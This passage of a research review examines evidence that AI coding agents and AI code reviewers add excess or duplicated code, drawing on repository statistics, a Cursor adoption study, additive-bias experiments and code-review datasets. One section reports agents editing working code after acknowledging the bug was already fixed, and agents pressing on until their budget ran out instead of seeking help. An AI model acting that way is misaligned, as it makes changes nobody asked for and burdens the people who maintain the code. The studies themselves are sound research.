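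The largest change is a 74% fall since 2023 in edits and deletions affecting code that nobody had touched for more than a year, according to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026). Compared with the period before AI tools spread, duplicated blocks of five or more lines are up 81% and moved code is down 70%. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, treats moved code as a sign of reuse, because developers often move lines when they turn existing code into something several parts of a program can share. Code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause is up 47%.

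This looks like the pattern in SlopCodeBench on a much larger scale, with developers and agents adding new code beside the old instead of revising it. The trend started before the latest agents. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* cites an earlier analysis of 211 million lines in which moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to under 10% by 2025, while copied code rose from 8% to 18%. In the newest data, Harding sees some signs that the trend is levelling off, including duplication rising more slowly.

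These findings are correlations, with no comparison group of similar projects that don't use AI. GitClear also sells tools for measuring code quality, so it benefits when code quality looks like a problem. The 74% figure could mean more than one thing. If it is based on a share of all changes, which is how GitClear reported moved code in its earlier analysis, a large increase in new code would lower that share even if nobody neglected the old code. For example, if 20 of every 100 changed lines used to involve old code, and developers then wrote four times as much new code while editing the same amount of old code, the share would drop from 20% to about 6%, a fall of 71%.

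Comparing heavy AI users with other developers doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups differ in other ways. Harding (2026), in *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output*, points out that senior engineers and start-up teams were often early adopters. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites GitClear's finding that daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but only about 12% more than they had produced a year earlier. A simpler reading is that most of these developers were already unusually productive, though Osmani takes the figures to mean four times the code for a tenth more value. The same caution applies to code churn, meaning code that developers rewrite or discard soon after writing it. GitClear found nine times as much churn among heavy AI users, but those users also produced four to ten times as much code that lasted.

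### Projects that adopted Cursor

A difference-in-differences study deals with part of this problem by comparing how two groups change over time. If complexity rises by 50% in projects that adopt a tool and by 10% in similar projects over the same months, the estimated effect of the tool is the difference, 40 percentage points. The groups do not need to start out identical, but the method assumes that they would have changed in the same way if nobody had adopted the tool.

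*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Projects can store instructions for Cursor in a special file, so the researchers used the date that file first appeared as the adoption date. They found 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 projects in the same programming languages that had similar recent activity and no sign of Cursor.

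They then used data from months without Cursor to predict how each adopter would have developed, and compared the prediction with what happened. Before adoption, the two groups had followed similar trends on all five measures. The average effects afterwards were:

| Measure | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | 4.4 |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | 13.7 |
| Warnings from an automated code checker | +30.3% | 6.7 |
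| Duplicated share of the code | +7.0% | 4.8 |
| Complexity of the whole codebase | +41.6% | 7.6 |

The changes in commits and duplication are small enough to be due to chance. The other three changes are statistically significant, though the change in added lines is only modestly so.

The gain in speed was brief. In the first month, developers added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. After the second month, neither measure was reliably higher than expected. Complexity and warnings stayed high throughout the six months charted.

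He and colleagues also found that higher complexity in one month predicted fewer added lines in the next. They doubt that complexity alone ended the early burst, because it had not risen enough. They suspect that many developers also grew frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

The 41.6% rise in complexity partly reflects how much code the adopters wrote, because bigger programs are more complex in total. When the researchers accounted for the month-by-month growth of each codebase, the effect on warnings disappeared and the effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. The smaller figure is the better guide to whether Cursor users wrote more complicated code than other developers would have written at the same pace. However, some of that extra complexity may have been necessary, so the figure isn't a direct measure of excess code.

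Several checks support the main result. Complexity and warnings rose more in projects where the people who had set up Cursor wrote at least 80% of the commits, as expected if Cursor was responsible. The pattern also held in an analysis of active months only, and in one that separated projects with signs of other AI tools.

The configuration file shows that someone tried Cursor, but not how much they used it. Some of the comparison projects probably used Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving a trace, so the study compares adopting Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, which often included some AI. The median project that adopted Cursor had three contributors. The data end in August 2025, before any of the models in the SlopCodeBench table came out.

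A newer study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), applies the same general method to records from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Reviewers may have been asking for bug fixes, simpler code or something else, so these results don't measure excess code. They do suggest that firms correct some problems in agents' patches before merging, which cannot happen in SlopCodeBench.

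### Agreement on complexity, less on duplication

SlopCodeBench and the Cursor study by He and colleagues both point to growing complexity. SlopCodeBench measures how much of the complexity is concentrated in a few functions, while the Cursor study adds it up across the codebase and gives extra weight to nested code, so the sizes of the two increases can't be compared.

The evidence on duplication is mixed. It nearly doubled in SlopCodeBench and rose by 81% in GitClear's data, while the Cursor study by He and colleagues found no clear change. Differences in how duplication is measured could explain much of the gap. GitClear counts repeated blocks of five lines in new changes. The checker in the Cursor study usually ignores anything shorter than ten statements or 100 tokens, and it reports duplicates as a share of the entire codebase, so older code dilutes the effect of new duplicates. An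 agent that keeps writing its own eight-line date parser would raise GitClear's figure but not the Cursor study's.

None of these studies can establish why the code gets worse. He and colleagues suggest that training may favour passing tests over readability, but their data contain no information about training. Orlanski and colleagues varied the model and the prompt, but their models differ in size, training data and rewards, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 cannot be attributed to any one of these. The set-up may contribute too, because an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning has to rediscover its own helper functions before it can reuse them. In real projects, deadlines and hurried reviews could produce the same pattern with any tool that makes code easier to write.

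To test the effect of rewards, researchers would need to train copies of one model with different rewards and run each through the same checkpoints. Letting some copies keep their notes between checkpoints would show how much of the duplication comes from losing those notes.

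## Experiments on whether people and language models prefer to add

Training rewards are one possible source of excess code, and human habit is another. Psychologists have found that people often solve problems by adding something when removing something would work as well or better. Language models learn from what people write, so they may have picked up the same habit, which could affect both coding agents and AI reviewers.

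### A Lego roof and a grid of squares

The best-known evidence is *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, which Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse and two colleagues published in Nature in 2021. In one experiment, they offered passers-by at a university a dollar to stabilise a Lego roof above a figurine. A single block at one corner held the roof up. Participants could add more supports for 10 cents each, or remove the block for free so that the roof rested on the wide pillar below.

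Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* reports that 40 of 98 people removed the block when they heard only that added pieces cost 10 cents. The researchers told another 99 that removing pieces was free, and 60 of them removed the block. Adams told UVA Today that both groups, when quizzed, knew removal was free. The reminder therefore seems to have worked by bringing removal to mind rather than by telling people anything new about the cost.

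In another task, people saw a grid of green and white squares and had to make the pattern symmetrical. Of 94 participants, 73 added green squares, 18 removed some, and three did neither. In a version where removal was the better solution, more people found it after three practice rounds. People who were distracted during the task removed less. Adams and her colleagues concluded that adding comes to mind first, and that people often settle on it before they consider removing anything.

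*Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (Meyvis and Yoon, 2021) reports that only 11% of the suggestions that staff and others sent to an incoming university president involved removing an existing rule, practice or programme. This count can't show whether more removals would have been better, and counting how often code reviewers suggest removals has the same limitation.

The preference for adding has limits. When the researchers included something obviously out of place, such as liver in a grilled cheese sandwich, most people removed it.

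### Criticisms and mixed replications

In *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021) argue that the materials encouraged adding. The Lego instructions without the reminder mentioned adding but not removing. The figurine drew attention to the front of the tower, where adding a block was the only option. The grids started about 63% white, which made the green squares look like the object to build on. Fischer and colleagues accept that this last criticism doesn't explain why distraction reduced removals.

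A larger set of ideas that Fillon and colleagues collected in 2022 supports the original finding. Participants suggested 1,155 additions and 297 removals, according to FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in a public record of replications.

Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) had less success in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*. They tested 55 adults in Sweden and the United States on each of the two tasks. The adults showed no preference for adding on grids designed to favour neither solution. In the Lego task, solutions that included some adding clearly outnumbered pure removals, but most of the people who added were American and most of those who only removed were Swedish. The order in which the instructions mentioned adding and removing made no difference. This counts against one of the criticisms, though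 a sample this small could miss a modest effect.

People probably do lean towards adding, but how strongly depends on the task.

### A possible route into training data

In *More is Better*, Winter, Fischer and colleagues (2023) looked for the same tendency in written and spoken English. In a large collection of American English, "add" appeared 200 times as often as "subtract", and "more" appeared 2.4 times as often as "less". The word for an increase was more common in all seven pairs they compared. The ratio of "add" to "subtract" exaggerates the difference, because people usually say "remove" or "take away" outside arithmetic.

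In a more useful test, Winter and colleagues gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, unfinished sentences such as "I suggest we improve this by" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "adding" and "removing". Going by the average log probabilities, "adding" was about 14 times as likely as "removing" after "improve" and similar verbs, and about three times as likely after more neutral verbs such as "change" and "revise".

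This makes training data a plausible source of the habit, but it doesn't show that word frequencies cause a model to write longer code. Suggestions to add may be common because people often need to add things. The collection also contained no code, while coding models are trained on a lot of it.

### Language models on the same kinds of task

In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) gave language models six short tasks. In one, the model had to say how to make a tower of five Lego bricks and a tower of four the same height. In others, it had to change a soup recipe or a sandwich with an odd ingredient, or improve a summary it had just written. The table shows how often three of the models added something (for the summary, how often the new version was longer).

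| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Lego towers | 76.4% | 100% | 1.9% |
| Ham and cheese sandwich with banana | 63.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Soup with 5 ingredients | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Soup with 50 ingredients | 62.4% | 89.3% | 71.1% |
| Model's own summary | 1.6% | 40.8% | Not tested |

The soup results look most like a habit of adding. Even with 50 ingredients, most answers added a new one, often while also removing something. In another task, the models had to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter. They nearly always produced "abba" instead of "bb".

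The other results vary too much to show a general preference. Llama removed a brick 98% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always shortened its own summary. Santagata and De Nobili usually repeated each question 1,000 times, which shows how consistently a model answers that question but not how it would answer others. They also told the models to imagine being a regular person in a scientific study, so some answers may be imitations of how people respond.

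Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive*, strategies, compared models directly with people. Across a grid task and a summary-editing task, people added in 57% of cases and GPT-4 in 71%. In a second study, the figures were 54% for people and 96% for GPT-4o. Uhler and colleagues also varied whether removing squares took fewer steps than adding them. These are the shares that added squares:

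| | Equal number of steps | Removing took fewer steps |
|---|---|---|
| People, first study | 65.7% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4 | 54.1% | 69.4% |
| People, second study | 69.1% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 96.3% |

Unlike the models, people switched to removing squares when that took fewer steps. The GPT-4 figures mean little, because it produced a symmetrical pattern in only about 2% of attempts. GPT-4o did much better when it drew the finished grid. It added squares in 95% of its correct grids, while people did so in 47% of their correct answers.

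In the summary task, GPT-4 lengthened the summary in 76% of attempts when told to "edit" it and in 96% when told to "improve" it. People in the second study also added more when told to "improve" than when told to "change". A request to improve a patch might produce more additions than a neutral request to revise it, though no one tested this on code.

All these models, even GPT-4o from 2024, came out well before the agents that now write and review most AI-produced code. No comparable experiment appears to have tested current models.

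### Agents that edit code they know is fixed

The more recent evidence covers unneeded edits in general, not only additions. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the agents they tested often changed working code after a bug was already fixed. They also analysed what Claude Sonnet 4.6 did during its runs.

When told to reproduce the bug before fixing it, the agent acknowledged in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already gone, but it left the code alone in only 65.5%. In at least 14% of runs, it edited code after acknowledging that the bug was fixed. When also told to make no changes if the bug was absent, it acknowledged the fix about as often (81.0%) but left the code alone in 80.5% of runs. The 14% is approximate because another model made some errors when classifying the records of these runs.

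Extra reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of runs at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at the highest, a gap that could be due to chance. A ready-made test for the fixed bug helped somewhat more, raising the share of runs that left the code alone from 60.5% to 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 65.0% to 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

One result doesn't fit the name "action bias" well. Gloaguen and colleagues also gave agents 150 issues that an earlier patch had failed to fix. When prompted with only the issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Both models therefore edited correct code more often than incorrect code. The comparison is rough because the two sets of issues differ, but a general tendency to edit should have produced many more changes to the broken code. The agents also seem to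 have trouble telling whether a fix is right.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, found a similar gap between what agents had evidence for and what they did. They gave agents repair tasks with added obstacles that the agents could not overcome without outside help. In nearly every run that needed help, the agent gathered enough evidence to show this, yet 34.0% of runs continued until the budget ran out. Giving agents a tool for requesting help cut that share to 6.7%.

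### Three explanations with different predictions

Suppose a pull request contains a helper function that the project doesn't need, and a reviewer suggests a test for it instead of its removal. The reviewer may not have thought of removing it, may have thought of it but considered it risky, or, if the reviewer is a model, may have learned in training to produce some change whether or not one is needed. Each explanation predicts that something different should help:

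| Explanation | What should help |
|---|---|
| Removal didn't come to mind | A reminder that removal is an option, or more time to think |
| Removal seemed risky | Evidence that nothing depends on the code |
| Training rewarded action | Making it clear that "no change needed" is an acceptable answer |

The Lego experiment is good evidence that people often don't think of removing things, because reminding them of something they already knew raised removals by 20 percentage points. Overlooking removal isn't the whole explanation, since 39 of the 99 people who got the reminder still didn't remove the block. The evidence for models is less direct. Agents in the RepoClean experiment deleted far more obsolete code when their instructions mentioned cleanup, as we would expect if they often overlook removal too. But models still left some of the code in place on tasks that asked only for deletion,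 so a reminder can't be enough on those tasks.

Risk is the least tested of the three. Removing a Lego block is free and easy to undo, so people in the experiment had little reason to worry about it. Outside the laboratory, removal can be socially risky. Hal Arkes, who studies decision-making and was not involved in the research, told Science News that leaders who add people and money make friends, while "subtraction has serious downsides". A developer who deletes a function may break code that someone else relies on. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents benefited from a ready-made test, which suggests that reassurance helps them hold back from editing, but holding back is different from deleting. A better experiment would have models review the same removable code with and without proof that nothing uses it.

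The effect of permission to stop or ask for help is consistent with the idea that training rewards action. But neither research team varied the training, so the agents may simply have been following a prompt that told them to fix something. A tendency to edit also doesn't by itself explain why a model would add code instead of deleting it. A reward based only on tests could make adding more likely, because it discourages optional cleanup.

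### From toy tasks to code review

Someone looking at a Lego tower can see every piece and what it supports, but a reviewer deciding whether a function is needed may have to search the rest of the project. A failure to suggest removal could therefore reflect missing information rather than a preference for adding. But code in an open pull request hasn't been merged yet, so usually only the rest of the patch depends on it. Leaving it out is safer than deleting old code, which should make removal easier to suggest in review than in maintenance.

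Editing a summary is more like reviewing a patch than stacking bricks is, because the editor starts with a finished text and decides what to change. The studies got conflicting results. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly shortened summaries, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o mostly lengthened them. Differences in the task may explain this. Uhler and colleagues supplied a summary of about 76 words and did not allow edits that stayed close to that length, while Santagata and De Nobili had the models write their own summaries and set no length limit.

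The sandwich results suggest that the kind of excess matters too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama readily removed a banana that plainly didn't belong. A debugging file left in a patch is also easy to spot, but a second date parser looks like any other useful function. A reviewer has to know about the first parser to object to the second.

Human reviewers outside programming also ask for additions. Winter and colleagues report that the reviewers of their own paper overwhelmingly requested extra analyses and explanations, and that only one suggestion involved a genuine removal. Some of those additions may well have improved the paper. To find out whether code reviewers share the habit, we need records of what they ask for and how the size of the code changes when authors accept their suggestions.

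## What AI and human reviewers change in real projects

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed the largest collection of such records, 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects on GitHub. On average, code grew more when developers adopted a suggestion from an AI reviewer than when they adopted one from a person. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether AI reviewers favour adding code, but the differences are small and have several possible explanations.

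### How the study detected adoption

A conversation here is a comment on specific lines of a pull request, plus any replies. AI reviewers, including Copilot, CodeRabbit and Claude Code, started 155,397 conversations, and people started the other 123,393. Zhong and colleagues extracted every code suggestion, 88,011 from AI reviewers and 25,673 from people.

Authors often accept a suggestion by retyping it or changing it slightly, so the researchers could not just count clicks. They first checked whether a later commit in the same pull request changed the line in question. They then split the old line, the suggested line and the committed line into terms, and compared them with this formula:

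```
similarity = terms in both fragments / terms in the larger fragment
```

A suggestion counted as adopted if the committed code was more similar to it than to the original code, no later commit reversed the change, and the project merged the pull request.

Suppose a reviewer suggests replacing `if len(items) > 0:` with `if items:`. Not counting brackets and colons, the change cuts the line from five terms to two.

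| Line the developer commits | Similarity to suggestion | Similarity to original | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if items:` | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 | Yes |
| `if len(items) > 1:` | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/5 = 0.80 | No |

The rule is a sensible way to exclude unrelated edits, but it handles deletions poorly. A suggestion to delete a line contains no terms, so its similarity to any committed code is zero, or undefined if the committed code is also empty. Unless the researchers handled empty suggestions separately, the study would have missed the simplest kind of code reduction, whether an AI or a human proposed it.

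### Most AI suggestions are not adopted

Developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. The gap is about as wide within each of the two main types of feedback:

| Type of feedback | Suggestions from people | Adopted | Suggestions from AI | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code improvement | 20,166 | 59.2% | 53,501 | 16.8% |
| Defects | 616 | 53.7% | 33,019 | 16.7% |
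| All types | 25,673 | 56.5% | 88,011 | 16.6% |

Projects adopted roughly 14,600 suggestions from AI reviewers and 14,500 from human reviewers, although the AI reviewers made many more.

The researchers also examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that had drawn a reply. The most common problem was incorrect code, in 28.7% of cases. Another 16.4% were unnecessary or dealt with something the code already handled. Accepting some of these would have added needless code, so people prevent some of the excess that AI reviewers propose by rejecting it. Figures based on adopted suggestions don't include these rejections.

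### What adopted suggestions did to the code

To measure the effect of a suggestion, Zhong and colleagues copied the file as it was before the change and applied only that change to the copy. They ran a commercial analysis program on both versions and subtracted the original's results from the copy's, which isolates the suggestion from the rest of the pull request. They excluded documentation and configuration files, which left 3,467 adopted suggestions from people and 5,518 from AI reviewers.

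The program produced 111 measures of size, complexity and how parts of the code depend on one another. Nine differed significantly between the two groups in the paper's November 2026 revision. Five of them are:

| Average change per adopted suggestion | People | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +0.087 | +0.241 |
| Executable statements | +0.033 | +0.093 |
| Functions | +0.003 | +0.010 |
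| Total cyclomatic complexity | −0.063 | +0.044 |
| Average cyclomatic complexity | −0.006 | +0.007 |

The other four are variants of the two complexity measures, so the nine results amount to one finding about size and one about complexity. Some differences would normally appear by chance in 111 comparisons, but the researchers used a correction that makes this unlikely.

On average, a hundred adopted suggestions add about 24 lines of code if they come from AI and about nine if they come from people. Human suggestions slightly reduce the code's complexity, while AI suggestions increase it. These changes would matter little in a single pull request. The 5,518 AI suggestions together added about 1,330 lines across all the projects, which is less than one agent can write in an afternoon.

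Some simplifications don't change the number of lines, statements or paths. For example, replacing `if len(items) > 0:` with `if items:` only shortens the line.

The averages also don't show how often reviewers suggest removing code. A reviewer who adds one line in 24 of 100 suggestions and leaves the line count unchanged in the rest averages +0.24 lines per suggestion, but so does a reviewer who adds one line in 62 and removes one in 38.

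### Different problems or longer fixes

AI reviewers may add more code than people because they write longer fixes for the same problem, or because they look for problems that take more code to fix. The study can't separate these explanations, but there is a strong hint that the second matters, since 37.5% of the AI suggestions address defects, compared with only 2.4% of those from people. Fixing a defect often means adding a check or a missing case, while an improvement may only rename a variable.

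A difference in mix alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose that every adopted suggestion about a defect adds 0.50 lines on average, and every other one adds 0.08, regardless of who makes it. These figures are invented, but the shares below come from the study's counts of adopted suggestions:

```
AI reviewers:  0.38 × 0.50 + 0.62 × 0.08 = 0.24 lines
people:        0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.08 = 0.09 lines
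```

These figures match the observed averages even though, in this example, AI and human reviewers fix each kind of problem with the same amount of code. The gap in complexity could arise in the same way. Comparing AI and human reviewers separately on defects and on improvements would answer much of the question.

If the mix is the cause, the code still grows by the same amount, but a project would need to ask its AI reviewer to look for needless code as well as bugs, rather than ask it for shorter fixes.

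AI and human reviewers also commented on different code. Zhong and colleagues list the programming language, the size of the pull request and the developer's experience among the factors that could affect the comparison. Some comments from human accounts may have been written with AI help, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

The format of code suggestions also limits the results. Each suggestion replaces a few lines in one place, so a reviewer can't use one to remove a function that six files call. Only 20.8% of the conversations people started include a suggestion, compared with 56.6% of those started by AI reviewers. People more often ask questions, such as why a change is there at all. A question can lead an author to delete fifty lines, but an analysis of suggestions would miss that deletion.

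The results vary by tool. Adopted suggestions from Greptile, one of the seven AI reviewers in the study, lowered cyclomatic complexity by 0.979 on average, far more than human reviewers' suggestions did, though a few large simplifications could account for this. Adopted suggestions from Cursor and Sourcery AI reduced the number of executable statements. Copilot, CodeRabbit, Gemini Code Assist and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the overall AI figures. An AI reviewer can therefore make code simpler on average, though the study doesn't explain why Greptile's suggestions did. The records also don't show which version of each tool wrote a comment, so newer versions can't be compared with older ones.

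### Which AI comments lead to changes

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) covers review comments of all kinds, not only code suggestions. The dataset contains 22,326 comments from 178 projects, made by 16 AI review tools that run through GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs. The main comparison uses 4,486 of these and 1,166 comments that people made in the same projects over the same periods.

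A language model judged whether each comment made a specific suggestion and whether later changes to the file carried it out. On 150 comments labelled by people, it separated the successful comments from the rest with 91.5% accuracy. Developers acted on 60% of the human comments and on between 0.9% and 19.2% of the comments from each of the four AI tools with enough data.

The most successful tool attached its comments to specific lines and used a prompt of more than 400 words that told the model to avoid generalities. The least successful tool posted general remarks about whole files. Developers also acted more often on comments they had asked for. For the most widely used tool, they acted on 12.8% of comments when someone had requested the review and 6.8% when it ran automatically.

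Comments that consisted largely of code did best. The table covers only comments that made a specific suggestion.

| Share of the comment that is code | AI comments acted on | Human comments acted on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 71.2% |
| Up to 11% | 7.2% | 65.6% |
| 11% to 26% | 5.7% | 75.8% |
| 26% to 52% | 10.5% | 78.5% |
| Over 52% | 23.2% | 89.9% |

This pattern may put removals at a disadvantage, since authors who mostly ignore AI comments without code may also ignore many requests for removal. A reviewer who wants a new check can write it out for the author to paste in, but one who wants a second date parser removed has little new code to show and must explain why the first is enough. This disadvantage is a guess, because Sun and colleagues did not separate removals from additions. The pattern could also reflect differences between tools, since the ones that offer code may give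 better advice in general.

In one of their examples, an AI reviewer kept asking for more code. A developer had written a test for a function that downsamples data, or reduces the number of data points. The reviewer asked for two more checks to confirm that the first and last timestamps stayed the same. The developer replied that downsampling need not preserve them and that the existing test was sufficient. When the reviewer persisted, the developer pointed out that rounding would make an exact comparison fail. The reviewer then proposed a version that allowed a small difference, and the developer added checks on the data range.

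Sun and colleagues present this as a success for interactive review. They may be right, because the new checks would catch a function that cut off the end of the data. But the developer had thought the shorter test was good enough, and nobody in the exchange considered whether the extra lines were worth maintaining.

These tools used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, so their low rates are weak evidence about current reviewers. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates for newer tools. Across 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python projects, developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of OpenAI Codex's.

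Better models may explain some of the increase, but the studies also measured different things. In the newer study, a comment counts as resolved when someone marks the conversation as resolved on GitHub, which they can do without changing the code. Zhong and colleagues required the code to change towards the suggestion. Like Sun and colleagues, Cynthia and colleagues found that including code helps. A code suggestion was the strongest predictor of whether developers resolved a comment.

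They also read 470 discussions of comments that remained unresolved. In 12 of these, the AI reviewer had asked for something the code already did. One developer answered a warning about possible bad input with "4 lines above is the check and handling for this use case." Accepting that comment would have duplicated the check. AI reviewers can also propose removals. One noticed an unnecessary use of `sudo`, which runs a program with administrator rights, and the developer acted on the comment.

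### Functions that disappear before merging

Some code is cut after a pull request opens and before it is merged. Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens to functions written by coding agents in *What to Cut?*. They examined 1,664 merged pull requests from 197 Python projects and checked which functions present at opening were missing from the merged version, using a program that recognises renamed or moved functions.

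Of 12,343 new functions, 323 (2.6%) were gone by the time of the merge. This rate is low mainly because about three-quarters of the pull requests had no revisions. In the 397 that were revised, 9.9% of the new functions disappeared, 6.0% individually and 3.9% because someone deleted the whole file.

Deleted functions tended to be longer than surviving ones and to have longer names. Watanabe and colleagues did not record why developers removed them. They mention changed requirements, design decisions and merging with existing code as possible reasons, but only the last is clearly a case of excess code. They also did not identify whether a human reviewer, an AI reviewer or the author asked for each deletion.

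The researchers then tried to predict which functions would be deleted, so that reviewers could look at those first. They trained a statistical model on 23 features, such as length, complexity and number of parameters, and excluded functions that were deleted along with their whole file. They compared the model with random guessing and with GPT-4o, which saw the code of one function at a time.

| Measure | Random guess | GPT-4o | Trained model |
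|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.500 | 0.621 | 0.871 |
| Recall | 47.5% | 2.6% | 82.5% |
| Precision | 1.5% | 0.2% | 4.9% |

AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen deleted function above a randomly chosen one that was kept, so 0.871 is a good score. The trained model also found most of the deleted functions, but developers kept about 95% of the functions it flagged. A reviewer would have to check roughly 3,300 flagged functions to find about 160 of the 200 or so that were deleted individually in the sample.

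GPT-4o missed nearly every deletion. In one case, it predicted that a function would survive because the code was readable and followed good practice, but developers deleted it. Watanabe and colleagues infer that language models "conflate local code quality with system-level necessity". This inference goes further than the experiment supports, because GPT-4o never saw the rest of the system.

Other studies of agents' pull requests also found that reviewers reduced code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 214 pull requests that people had revised after an agent wrote them. Some revisions removed unused imports. Others removed duplication, including one in which a reviewer merged setup code from several parts of a program into a single service. But people also added code during review, building new features in 15.4% of cases.

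Whether needless code gets removed depends largely on how closely reviewers look. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study of one AI project, crewAI, in which agents often ignored opportunities to reuse existing code, yet reviewers responded more positively, or at least more neutrally, to the agents' work than to people's. It also cites a broader comparison in which the median pull request received no comments on specific lines, whether an agent or a person had written it, so needless code can be merged without anyone questioning the lines that contain it.

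### Counting proposed removals

None of these studies counts how often AI reviewers propose removing code. The closest count is for human reviewers, in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026). They sorted 447 human comments on 179 pull requests by the change each requested. In 42 (9.4%), the reviewer asked the author to remove unneeded code.

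The researchers then gave GPT-4 Turbo the same files and changes and asked it to list any issues. It made about 2.4 times as many recommendations as the human reviewers had, but matched only 10% of theirs. It matched 8% of their refactoring comments, the group that includes removals.

One of the removals GPT-4 Turbo missed was in Jenkins, a tool for automating software builds. A developer had added a condition to ensure that a user ID was neither missing nor blank, but the next line still called a function that guards against a missing value. A human reviewer pointed out that the call was now pointless. GPT-4 Turbo did not, even though the code it received included both lines. Other removals depended on code it couldn't see. For example, one check was redundant because another function already performed it.

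Missing information does not fully explain the poor match. When Crupi and colleagues gave the model all the changed files and as many of the imported files as would fit, the match rate fell from 10% to 4%. The share of pull requests in which the model found nothing to criticise rose from 4% to 56%. The model may have handled long inputs poorly, a weakness that newer models may not share.

In 61 of the 179 pull requests (34%), GPT-4 Turbo made at least one comment about cloned, deprecated, unneeded or commented-out code that no human reviewer had made. The 42 human requests for removal involved at most 42 pull requests (23%). This counts against the idea that AI reviewers hardly ever notice excess code, but the two figures are not equivalent, because the AI category is broader and the model commented more on everything. It raised bugs, robustness or error handling in 126 pull requests, about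 twice as many as excess code. In a sample of its comments that no human had made, only about 40% identified a meaningful problem, and the researchers did not report the share for comments on excess code.

Most other studies group comments in categories that don't separate out requests to remove code. Cynthia and colleagues used 15 categories, none of them for unneeded code. A request to delete a duplicate function might count as "organization of code" or "solution approach", along with requests that make code longer. Their category for functional defects, which makes up 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex, covers faults whose repair "often requires additional code or major fixes". This wording suggests that resolving most of these comments adds code, but no one has counted how many do.

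*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) comes a little closer with its "undo" theme, which covers requests to revert or abandon a change and accounts for 10% of about 19,000 comments on agents' pull requests. A revert can shrink the code, but it can also restore code that the change had deleted. General cleanup falls under another theme, which also includes managing dependencies.

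No published study appears to count how often AI reviewers propose a net code reduction, or to compare that rate with human reviewers' on the same pull requests. A first estimate could use the existing set of 113,684 suggestions that Zhong and colleagues extracted. Each suggestion pairs some lines with a proposed replacement, so a program could count how many replacements are shorter, including those that developers rejected. This count would miss removals that reviewers requested in words, and would probably undercount people's proposals more than AI reviewers', since people attach code to their comments less often.

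## What AI review tools are told to look for and how they are scored

Most AI review tools come with instructions to look for bugs, and most benchmarks for these tools reward finding them. A tool with those instructions can correctly report no bugs in a patch that contains a working but needless function. A few newer commands look for needless code, and some scoring methods would give credit for removing it.

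### Default instructions

Here is what several tools look for unless someone changes their settings:

| Tool | Default focus |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's managed Code Review | Bugs that would break a program in production |
| Anthropic's `/code-review` command | Bugs, plus reuse, simplification and efficiency with some models and effort levels |
| Anthropic's `/simplify` command | Cleanup only |
| OpenAI's Codex on GitHub | High-priority issues only, rated P0 or P1 |
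| GitHub Copilot's command-line review | Important findings only |

Anthropic explicitly excludes formatting preferences and missing tests from the managed service's default scope. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the limit on Codex keeps its comments on serious risks. The description of Copilot's prompt comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* by Yang, He and colleagues (2026), who used it in an experiment. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's default for pull requests mentions duplicated or unnecessary code.

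Projects can widen these defaults. OpenAI suggests that a team that cares about typos in its documentation can tell Codex to treat them as P1, and a team could do the same for duplicated functions. Anthropic's service reads similar instructions from `REVIEW.md`, but Anthropic's sample file ranks refactoring suggestions as "Nit at most" and allows five nits per review. If a review finds six poorly named variables and a duplicate date parser, all seven are nits, so two of them appear only as a number in the summary, and the parser could be one of the two.

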